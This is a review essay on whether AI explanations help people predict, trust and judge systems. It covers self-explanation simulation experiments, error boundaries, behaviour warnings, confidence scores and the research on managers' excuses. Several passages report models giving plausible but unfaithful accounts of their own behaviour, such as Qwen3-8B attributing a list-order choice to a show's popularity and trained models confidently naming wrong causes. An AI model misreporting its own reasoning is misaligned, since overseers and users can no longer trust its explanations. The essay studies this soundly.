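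The difference between the two results is probably due largely to the tasks. When the answer is yes or no, a short reason may help a simulator as much as a long one. In the passage task, the simulator also has to predict when a model will abstain. In one example, a model reasoned that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not one of Eastern Medicine. Without this reasoning, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a founding date for the Eastern office, but with it, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would abstain.

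Much of this help did not depend on which model had done the reasoning, as with the explanations swapped between models in the earlier experiment. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the simulator was predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting the other two models.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

All these experiments began with questions that the researchers had chosen. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations with chatbots, using an automated procedure they call CHIVE. It has four steps:

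1. A model responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The second model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses each time, and records how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed cause.

One of the conversations contained code that produced random numbers from two inputs, named "max" and "min". The code multiplied a random fraction by the first input, rounded down, and added the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

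In further edits, Gemma made the mistake about 57 per cent of the time with the names "upper" and "lower". Removing all the surrounding code made no difference, and adding a comment describing what the two inputs did barely helped. The resulting explanation was that names suggesting a range caused the mistake. A programmer who knows this can predict when the mistake will recur and avoid it by choosing other names.

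Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. The true claims came from edits that shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the false ones from edits that shifted it by at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.814 on claims about Gemma.

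They then gave the predictor three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and a third breaks them into labelled features. Auditors had used all three to find behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. In this test, the predictor scored 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with them, so none helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictor, the tool that writes descriptions lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

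The tools usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The written descriptions stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" on the streaming site Twitch, though the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

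Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, and gave the answers to five simulators of varying ability. None of the simulators predicted the models' behaviour better with these explanations than from the conversation alone. Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning shows how an explanation can sound right but miss the cause. A user asked it to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the show was last on the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

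### Training models to explain or predict themselves

If models are poor at explaining their own behaviour, training might improve their explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well a simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour, and training the model to raise that score. In one example, a model's explanation is that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The rule is a bad one, but if the explanation is accurate, a safety team can predict that the model will refuse a history student who asks about the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and may help someone who asks about poison.

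*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied this idea to step-by-step reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on a broader range of benchmark questions. A model can learn to mention a familiar kind of hint without getting much better at explaining anything else.

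Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on the explanations from their investigations, which covered far more varied causes. The new explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but made strong simulators less accurate. The models had learned to name specific edits that would change their behaviour, but the edits they confidently named were often wrong. Strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation, so believing these explanations was more likely to worsen their predictions. After training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict in 84 per cent of the quarrels where the opinion had mattered, and in 82 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model distinguished the two cases better, at 61 and 31 per cent.

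Training worked better on a narrower task, in which the researchers described an edit to the prompt and the model answered yes or no to whether its behaviour would change. Both models improved greatly on new conversations, including simulated safety tests unlike anything in their training. They came close to Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations, but did not clearly beat it. The skill carried over unevenly to hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B said that every hint about the quarrels had mattered. Afterwards it said so for 82 per cent of the hints that had mattered and 9 per cent of those that had not. Qwen3.5-397B rarely acknowledged that a hint had mattered, even after training.

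In the same experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage from self-knowledge, unlike Mayne and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. The same held with the roles reversed. Both findings can be true, because the advantage in Mayne and colleagues' experiment was only a few points and came from explanations, while this test used yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may need much more training on such varied behaviour before any self-knowledge shows.

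Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than training but has its own risk, because it can make explanations more plausible and less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompts guided the models with a rationale, the edits were smaller and agreed better with the reasons people gave, but they changed the decision less often.

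### Can a language model stand in for a user?

Except for the 28 volunteers, all the simulators in these experiments were language models. Poché and colleagues, who found that simulators can match a classifier's outputs without any explanation, give more reasons for caution. On one set of film reviews, their simulators gave the true label almost every time, regardless of what else was in the prompt. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Two explanations of a program that identified people's professions also got the same average score on one set of jobs, although one linked dentists to teeth and dentistry and the other showed words like "Professor" and "Faculty".

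Explanations made the clearest difference on hard tasks, such as when the simulator had to tell anger from annoyance. On easy tasks, a simulator that solves the problem itself scores about the same with and without an explanation, so the test understates what the explanation contains. This shortcut therefore cannot account for the gains Mayne and colleagues found. Leaked labels can inflate a score, but the problem Poché and colleagues exposed arises when researchers hide the names of the possible answers, which Mayne and colleagues left visible.

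Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the model was wrong, because a simulator cannot predict those by solving the task correctly. They also recommend using several simulators and adding a worthless explanation that only reveals the hidden labels, to see whether it beats the real ones. These precautions make automated scores more trustworthy, but they do not show that the same explanations would help people.

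The evidence on whether automated simulators can stand in for people is discouraging. Hong and Roth's weaker simulator agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. When the follow-up question reversed an assumption, agreement fell to 35 per cent without explanations and 30 per cent with them. Simulators can also read thousands of explanations with the same attention, whereas people tend to skim. A large improvement in simulators' predictions is therefore a reason to run a test with people, but cannot replace one.

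### Why some experiments found gains and others none

The biggest difference between Mayne and colleagues' study and that of Karvonen and colleagues is probably the kind of task, as the latter suggest. A heart-disease record contains only a few facts, so any reasonable explanation will mention some of them, and the test then changes one or two. A long conversation, by contrast, could affect a model in a great many ways. CHIVE also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so the obvious explanation was more likely to be wrong. The *Phineas and Ferb* case is typical, since few people would guess that the order of the list mattered more than the show.

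The experiments also differed in how much predictors knew before seeing any explanation. Mayne and colleagues' predictors started with a bare answer. Explanations had less to add in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, because predictors already had the model's full response and knew how often the behaviour occurred and which edit was being tested. In the random-number case, the full response worked through the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range.

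Stronger predictors also tend to gain less from explanations. Hong and Roth's stronger simulator gained half as much as the weaker one, and the trained Qwen explanations made the strongest simulators' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the best available, and that better ones might either get more from an explanation or need it less. Repeating their test with a predictor such as Claude Opus 4.8 would show which of these happens.

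The bank's loan applications resemble Mayne and colleagues' records, because each consists of a few named facts and leads to one of two answers. If a language model made the decisions, its explanations might well help an applicant predict what would happen if she paid off her car. A chatbot's explanation of why it gave her strange advice halfway through a long conversation would be much less reliable.

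## What tells users in advance where a system will fail?

An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what the bank's system will decide next time, but a loan officer who can overrule the system needs to know when it will be wrong. She can rarely learn this from an explanation of one refusal. Suppose the system makes nearly all its mistakes on self-employed applicants because it misreads irregular income. An officer who knows this can check those files by hand and leave the rest, even if she doesn't know how the system works.

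Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the conditions under which a system errs its *error boundary*. They define it formally as a function that takes an input and the system's output, and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. The officer's mental model is her own version of that function, built from what she can see in the file. Where her version differs from the real one, she accepts bad advice or overrides good advice.

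### Which error boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary with a game set on an assembly line. For each object on the line, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. A worker could accept the recommendation, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the right answer and earned nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, then

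expected earnings from accepting = 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

so accepting pays only when p is above 80 per cent. The researchers made the defects follow a random rule that workers could not learn, so the only way to score well was to learn where Marvin failed. They hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may make people look quicker to learn than they are.

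In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and learned to override it on those too. The worker then made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour was irrelevant. Most of this worker's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Random errors also made learning harder. Workers still improved with practice if Marvin failed on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in the risky group and never outside it. If it failed on 85 per cent of that group and 15 per cent of everything else, about half of workers chose correctly throughout. However, with those error rates, accepting Marvin's advice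 outside the risky group earned only 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to accept it instead of pressing the button.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate system can be the better choice if its errors are easier to anticipate. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes a similar suggestion, based on a study of a combat game in which researchers had planted failures in the AI. For example, the AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner, preventing the failure instead of just overriding it. Both studies used artificial failures with precise rules. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

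### Warnings about particular kinds of case

Marvin's workers learned each lesson by making a mistake. A developer who has tested a system could instead tell users where it does badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) calls such information a *behavior description*, and gives the example of telling users that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53 per cent of the time. Developers often can't simply fix a failure they find, because the fix may need expensive new data or break something else.

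The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks. In each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus warnings. Everyone labelled 30 items. The AI's answers were mock-ups. They were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one difficult group and one of five in another. Warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" appeared next to the difficult items.

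| Task | Items with warnings | Overall accuracy with AI and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Significantly higher than without AI |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Significantly higher than without AI |

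Adding warnings to the AI's answers did not make people significantly more accurate overall in any of the tasks. But on the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the warnings removed this harm.

With the hotel reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the difficult items. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong. There were only two possible answers, so people could have used the warning to reverse advice that was right 20 per cent of the time and been right 80 per cent of the time. Most of the gain came from the ordinary reviews, where people seemed to rely on the AI more once they had seen that its weak spots came with a warning. The warnings did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI.

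### Teaching people where a system fails

Cabrera and colleagues warned participants when an item was difficult. Other researchers have tried to teach people to recognise such items themselves. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty online workers each did nine practice questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, compared two related questions that called for opposite decisions about using the AI, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust it.

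After the lessons, the workers faced 15 test questions. For each one, they could write their own answer or let the AI answer without seeing its answer first. They averaged 58.2 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measured how closely the words matched the right answer. Another 50 workers, who got no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, averaged 57.6.

Only half of the taught workers wrote accurate lessons. They averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half, though people who write accurate lessons may also be more careful. Even the workers with accurate lessons often ignored them. When they let the AI answer, the average score was only 53.4, but if they had followed their lessons, they would have let it answer only on topics where it was always right. Another group practised without the paired questions and saw words highlighted by LIME, which explains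 single decisions. Only 14 of the 50 workers in that group wrote accurate lessons.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the lessons. Their program searches for groups of similar cases where people would do better to change how they use the AI. A language model then describes each group and revises the description against counterexamples. Its first description of one group of road images mentioned a highway at night but not the lack of traffic. After the program supplied a picture of a busy city street at night as a counterexample, the model added that the roads were clear.

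Training with these descriptions made people 5.2 per cent more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs. Before the lessons, participants also saw a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image. The AI was 62 per cent accurate on images with one to four traffic lights, compared with 78 per cent overall, but a user who could tell that an image was of this kind would already know the answer. For features a user could see more easily, such as daytime or few pedestrians, the AI's accuracy was always within about 5 percentage points of the average.

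The same training had no effect when people used GPT-3.5 to help answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Showing people recommendations about when to use the model, without any training, made their answers worse.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. A pattern of failure is worth teaching only if it accounts for many of the model's mistakes and the model often fails where the pattern applies. They measured these properties as follows:

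coverage = mistakes that fit the pattern / all mistakes

error ratio = mistakes that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

If a model makes 100 mistakes, 20 of them on fractions, and gets 40 other fraction problems right, the pattern "fractions" has a coverage of 20 per cent and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong to 40 right). The researchers treated 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as the minimum worth teaching. GPT-3.5 had patterns above this level in both subjects they checked, mathematics and health. But the automated method from 2023 described known patterns poorly. Its descriptions scored 3.25 at best on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Giving another language model the mistakes and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, scoring up to about 4.5.

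The earlier experiment had also measured whether people answered more questions correctly, but a person may realise that the model will get a statistics question wrong and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each question, before and after teaching them the 2023 descriptions. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures, and the average effect was large (d = 0.88, p = .0009). Practice may explain part of the gain, because the participants saw the same questions twice and there was no untaught comparison group. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

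The average also includes some large losses. On questions about global facts, people's accuracy at anticipating the model's failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64 to 12 per cent and on machine learning from 50 to 8 per cent. People apparently applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. An accurate rule about where a model fails can therefore still lead to worse forecasts if users can't tell which cases it covers.

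### Confidence scores

A *confidence score* is a system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Users don't have to learn or match any pattern, because the score comes with each answer. If Marvin had displayed a reliable score, workers could have earned the most by accepting its advice whenever the score was above 80 per cent. For this to work, the score has to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a score of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time.

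If the system gives a reason, such as "Refused because of irregular income", the loan officer knows what to check but not how often the system gets such cases wrong. From a confidence score, as in "Refused, 60 per cent confident", she can see that this file deserves a second look, but she can't tell what might be wrong with it or which future files will cause trouble.

There is some evidence that confidence scores help. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which people judged whether someone's income was above a certain level, and did better when they saw estimates of both the AI's confidence and their own. In the traffic-light task, training improved accuracy even though the display already included the AI's confidence and a box showing where it had detected a light. Bansal and colleagues also cite research showing that people have trouble interpreting statements of probability.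 Other researchers have proposed adjusting the displayed score to make people rely on the AI more or less, but Mozannar and colleagues object that this deliberately misleads people about the AI's ability.

### What people infer from a chatbot's other answers

Most people who use a chatbot get no training and work out what it can do from its previous answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

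For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make followed a pattern, and after the researchers trained BERT on the survey, it could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes an estimate 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent. For example, people are unlikely to expect more of a model in chemistry after it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but they are more likely to change their expectations if it gets the colour question wrong.

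Inferring from one correct answer that someone can handle related questions is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can go wrong with a language model. People who saw Llama-2 70B correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It tracked which positions players had swapped in one football puzzle and failed on another with nearly the same wording. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but could not say which of two simple actions was clearly wrong.

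Vafa and colleagues show that, for this reason, a more capable model can perform worse in practice. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users correctly limit the weaker model to arithmetic but assume the stronger one can do all mathematics, the stronger one will make more mistakes.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored each pairing of a belief with an outcome:

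score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the user's belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and α is how much mistakes matter. The user relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a high α represents a cautious user. For a user with a threshold of 50 per cent, GPT-4 had the best average score of eight models, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user with a threshold of 99 per cent, it had the worst, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, at 0.392. The gap between those last two scores is small, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the reversal is suggestive at most. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

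### Published specifications and test results

Users might also anticipate a model's behaviour from documents its developer publishes. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Someone who reads that a model should refuse a certain kind of request can predict a refusal, much as the loan applicant could use the clerk's rule about debt. But such predictions are reliable only if the model usually behaves as intended. Developers report measured results, often including failure rates on safety tests, in system cards, which are documents released with a model.

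None of the experiments on warnings and training used these documents, so they don't show whether reading them helps people predict a model better. The closest evidence concerns stated accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes large randomised experiments on whether a model's stated accuracy affects laypeople's trust, measured partly by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) report that it did, but that the effect faded quickly once people saw the model in action.

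An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show where the failures are. Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who used their AI that it was 90 per cent accurate, though it was right on only 73 per cent of the items they saw. People who were given only the 90 per cent figure kept following the AI's advice about woodpeckers, where it was right one time in five. A system card that breaks down failures by type of request would be closer to the warnings that helped, provided users could recognise the types.

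### Unknown failures, updates and the effort of learning

Stringham and colleagues point out that if the test data contain no examples of a failure, later steps cannot find it or teach users about it. A partial list of failures could even make users more likely to accept the ones it omits. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, participants who relied on the AI more when there was no warning were right to do so, because it was 95 per cent accurate on those items. If the developer had overlooked a third group of difficult items, the same habit would have led them to accept the AI's mistakes on that group.

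Users' knowledge of where a system fails can also go out of date when the system is updated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the bank's old system is right on 80 files in 100 and the new one on 85, but the new one gets 10 of the original 80 wrong. The new system is more accurate but only 87.5 per cent compatible, and the 10 new mistakes are in files that the loan officer has learned not to check. Bansal and colleagues report that such an update can make the person and the AI less accurate as a team.

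Users may also need new lessons when they switch language models. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem that GPT-3.5 got wrong often enough to be worth teaching users about. These covered 37.6 per cent of its mistakes. GPT-4o had one such type, covering 11.2 per cent. Users of the newer model have less to remember, but the lesson leaves out almost nine-tenths of its mistakes.

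Learning also takes time. The nine practice questions in the 2021 experiment lengthened the session from 10 to 20 minutes, and half of the workers still drew the wrong lessons. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping warnings short and limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore constant alerts. Developers who follow this advice leave out rarer failures they already know about.

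## Why do explanations make a decision seem fair or excusable?

Warnings and confidence scores help a loan officer catch a system's mistakes, but an applicant who has just been refused may care more about whether the bank treated her fairly. The branch manager's talk of responsible lending and the complaints officer's story about an out-of-date file were both meant to influence her opinion of how the bank had treated her. Psychologists have studied such explanations since the early 1980s, mostly by looking at how managers explain pay cuts, layoffs and refused requests.

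### Would, could and should

Many of these researchers rely on *fairness theory*, which the psychologists Folger and Cropanzano proposed in 1998. According to the theory, people judge a bad outcome by imagining how things might have gone otherwise. They ask three questions:

- Would I have been better off if something else had happened?
- Could the person responsible have acted differently?
- Should that person have acted differently?

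People see the outcome as unfair only if they answer yes to all three questions. They can start with any of the questions, and they stop if the answer is no (Farthing, 2011, *Cognitions and Emotions*).

According to Shaw and James, in *Curiosity as a moderator of explanation effects on counterproductive outcomes*, people stop blaming a decision-maker once they have a satisfactory answer to either of two questions, whether the decision-maker could have acted differently and whether they should have. The refused applicant would have been better off with the loan. The complaints officer argues that the bank could not have acted differently, because it had no way of knowing that the file was out of date. The manager accepts that the bank could have lent her the money, but denies that it should have.

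Someone at the bank could also challenge the "would" question by telling the applicant that the repayments would have left her worse off. *Managerial explanation and fairness in organizational change implementation* (Choi, 2008) calls this a reframe. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) classes a similar tactic, in which a manager suggests a kinder standard of comparison, as justification.

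All three questions are about a decision the bank has already made, so a good answer need not tell the applicant what will happen if she applies again. Some answers do, because whatever prevented one approval may prevent the next. A clerk who says the law forbids the bank to lend to anyone under 18 is making an excuse, but a 17-year-old can use it to predict the result of every application he makes until he turns 18.

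### How much explanations help

In their meta-analysis *To justify or excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) combined results from 54 independent samples. People who received explanations tended to see decisions as fairer, cooperate more and retaliate less.

| Reaction | Correlation with receiving an explanation |
|---|---|
| Seeing the procedure as fair | .26 |
| Seeing the outcome as fair | .21 |
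| Cooperating in one's own job, such as being motivated | .24 |
| Helping beyond one's own job | .28 |
| Active retaliation, such as theft | −.32 |
| Passive retaliation, such as anger and blame | −.35 |
| Leaving an existing relationship, such as a job | −.07 |
| Avoiding a possible one, such as future business | −.14 |

After statistical correction, the first two figures rise to .32 and .26. Shaw and colleagues call the effects strong, but a correlation of .32 means explanations account for only about a tenth of the variation in how fair people think a procedure is. Explanations also did little to stop people leaving.

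Both excuses and justifications helped, but excuses helped more, with a correlation .14 higher. Explanations made more difference when the outcome was bad or the moral stakes were high.

*Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, an article in the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, reports the researchers' reasoning that a good excuse shows nothing else was feasible, so people have no better option to compare with what happened. A justification still lets them decide whether the goal was worth the harm. For example, the applicant can't easily argue that the bank should have known something it had no way of knowing, but she can tell the manager that her debts are her own business.

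### Doubts about excuses

Farthing's results cast doubt on that reasoning. Most earlier researchers had varied the explanations people received, but she directly varied the harm, the decision-maker's freedom to choose and the moral violation. In one experiment, students took part in a simulated organisation, and in another they read about how someone else had fared. The combination of harm and a moral violation most strongly affected perceived fairness, anger and later behaviour. Whether the decision-maker had a choice made little difference. If the "could" question matters so little, answering it probably doesn't explain the advantage of excuses. Excuses may work partly by changing people's answer to the "should" question, since a manager with no alternative hasn't shown contempt for anyone.

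In Choi's survey of 483 employees about changes in their organisations, employees also saw a change as less fair when managers made excuses by denying responsibility for it. They saw it as fairer when managers told them it would benefit them or appealed to a goal such as beating competitors. A survey can't establish that the excuses made the changes seem less fair, but "I had to keep to the policy" may sound weak from managers because they usually plan organisational changes.

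The timing of an excuse may matter too. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe research by Conlon and Murray in which customers who had complained to a company reacted better when it accepted responsibility than when it denied it. By the time people complain in writing, they have usually decided whom to blame. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that a justification may work best while people are still deciding whether they were treated unfairly, an excuse while they are deciding who is responsible, and an apology after that. They admit that people may pass through these stages too quickly for the differences to matter.

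A successful excuse can also damage a manager's reputation. In a 1998 experiment by Bobocel and others, participants imagined that their manager had refused a request. When the manager shifted responsibility to someone else, participants found the manager more likeable but a weaker leader. A bank that blames the supplier of its AI system takes a similar risk, because customers may ask why it bought the system and let it decide on loans.

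### When an explanation does more harm than silence

An explanation usually helps only if people find it adequate and sincere. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report experiments by Greenberg in which explanations worked better when they were thorough, and better still when the person giving them also showed concern.

Detailed explanations do not help everyone. Shaw and James told students that they would get one point of course credit for taking part in an experiment, not the two they expected. The experimenter gave either a detailed or a vague reason, aloud or on paper. The researchers measured the students' anger and anxiety, how well they did on two tasks, and whether they stole expensive-looking pens. Detailed and spoken explanations did more good for curious students than for less curious ones, who, to the researchers' surprise, reacted worse when given them.

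Poor explanations can be worse than none. In a study by Bobocel and Farrell, people who read an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy thought it less fair than people who read no explanation. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee found that people who got bad news with a polite message or an apology that contained no substance felt more unfairly treated, and more manipulated, than people who got the bad news alone.

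This seems to contradict the 1978 library copier experiment, in which "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real reason. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a theory that could account for the difference. People who lack the time or motivation to examine a message rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that experts are right, while people who examine it carefully respond to the quality of its arguments. People have little reason to think hard about a stranger's request for a small favour, but someone who has just received bad news has more reason to examine the explanation and may notice that it is empty. When Bobocel and Zdaniuk wrote, researchers had not yet tested the theory on managers' explanations. If it is right, telling the applicant that she "did not meet our lending criteria" is more likely to annoy her than reassure her.

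People's history with an organisation affects which explanations they accept. Nurses in one hospital were more likely to believe management's reasons for a reorganisation if they trusted management and if their colleagues believed the reasons too. In another study, Black participants found the mistreatment of a hypothetical Black employee no less unfair when an excuse was given. The researchers attributed this to participants identifying with the victim and having experienced injustice themselves. An explanation that seems adequate to a bank's own staff may therefore not convince customers who have good reason to distrust banks.

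### Explaining an algorithm's decision

Some researchers define the fairness of computer decisions mathematically, while others draw on philosophy and social science, including the research on managers. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and described four kinds of fairness that some researchers have adapted from that research:

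- Distributive fairness is about who gets what.
- Procedural fairness is about how the decision-maker reaches decisions, for instance whether it applies the same criteria to everyone.
- Interpersonal fairness is about respect, which for an algorithm can include respecting privacy.
- *Informational fairness* is the perception that one was given adequate and candid reasons for a decision.

Research on human decisions suggests that a thorough explanation helps people judge whether a procedure was fair, and that people who think it was fair are more likely to accept the outcome. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, point out that this is a reason to give people a right to explanations of automated decisions.

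Three experiments, in the laboratory and online, tested whether explanations of automated decisions affect people's sense of justice in a similar way. Participants read fictional cases in which a computer decided against someone. The decisions concerned loans, promotions, car insurance prices, seats on overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. The explanations came in four styles, one of which listed the factors in the decision and how strongly each counted for or against the person.

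Participants judged the computer's decisions by the same kinds of fairness that people apply to human decisions. But the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same participant saw several styles. When each participant saw only one, differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanations. Applicants normally get only one explanation, so a bank that asks people to compare several could greatly overestimate how much the style will matter to applicants.

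The participants' comments show how an explanation can make a decision seem less fair by exposing a bad reason. They worried that decisions were arbitrary, that the system generalised from other people, and that it treated people without dignity. Suppose an insurer tells a careful driver that her premium rose because people her age have more accidents. She learns that it judged her by other people's driving, and she may think the price less fair than she did before. The explanation still helps her predict the insurer's decisions, since she can expect a lower premium when she is older.

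Binns and colleagues measured only perceptions of justice and deliberately did not assess how faithfully an explanation conveys a system's actual logic, so an invented reason could score as well as a true one in an experiment like theirs. They warn that a style of explanation that raises perceived justice by exploiting people's cognitive biases may be open to the objection that it manipulates them.

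### Robots that break one rule to keep another

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 people in total, in which robots could follow one norm only by violating another. A mere explanation gave the reason for the robot's action, while a justification also named the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications reduced people's disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people blamed the robot for the action but still valued its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

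The robot experiments do not contradict the finding that excuses help more than justifications. Shaw and colleagues compared justifications with excuses, mostly in research on human managers, while the robot experiments compared justifications with explanations that mentioned no values. A justification could be better than an explanation of that kind and still be worse than an excuse. The robots also had a partial excuse, because they had to break one of two norms.

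Excuses may work differently for machines than for managers. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people kept more trust in a robot when it admitted an internal fault than when it shifted the blame. It also cites a study in which humanlike systems regained more trust when they blamed themselves for a mistake, while machinelike systems regained more when they blamed their surroundings.

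A robot's justification could also help people predict what it will do. Suppose a care robot tells a patient's daughter, against his wishes, that he has missed his medicine. If the robot explains, "He missed two doses," the family learns what prompted the report. If it says, "I put his safety before his privacy," they can predict what it will do when the two conflict again, provided the robot really ranks them that way. The robot experiments tested whether justifications reduced blame and restored trust, not whether people could predict the robot's next choice. If a robot abandoned its stated principle in the next case, as GPT-5.2 did in the moral dilemma, its justification could lead people to trust it but expect the wrong behaviour.

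### Apologies

A person who apologises accepts responsibility and doesn't try to make the harm seem smaller. Shaw and colleagues left apologies out of their meta-analysis, and the evidence on them is mixed. Mroz and Allen (2019), in *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*, studied how people react to a colleague who arrives late for a meeting. An excuse was better than no explanation, but it was not always clear how an apology compared with either. In theory, an excuse works before people have decided who is responsible, and an apology works afterwards by making them less angry. Mroz and Allen also found that excuses and apologies may not be fully distinct outside the laboratory. People probably combine the two, as in "Sorry, my train was late", more often than they use either alone.

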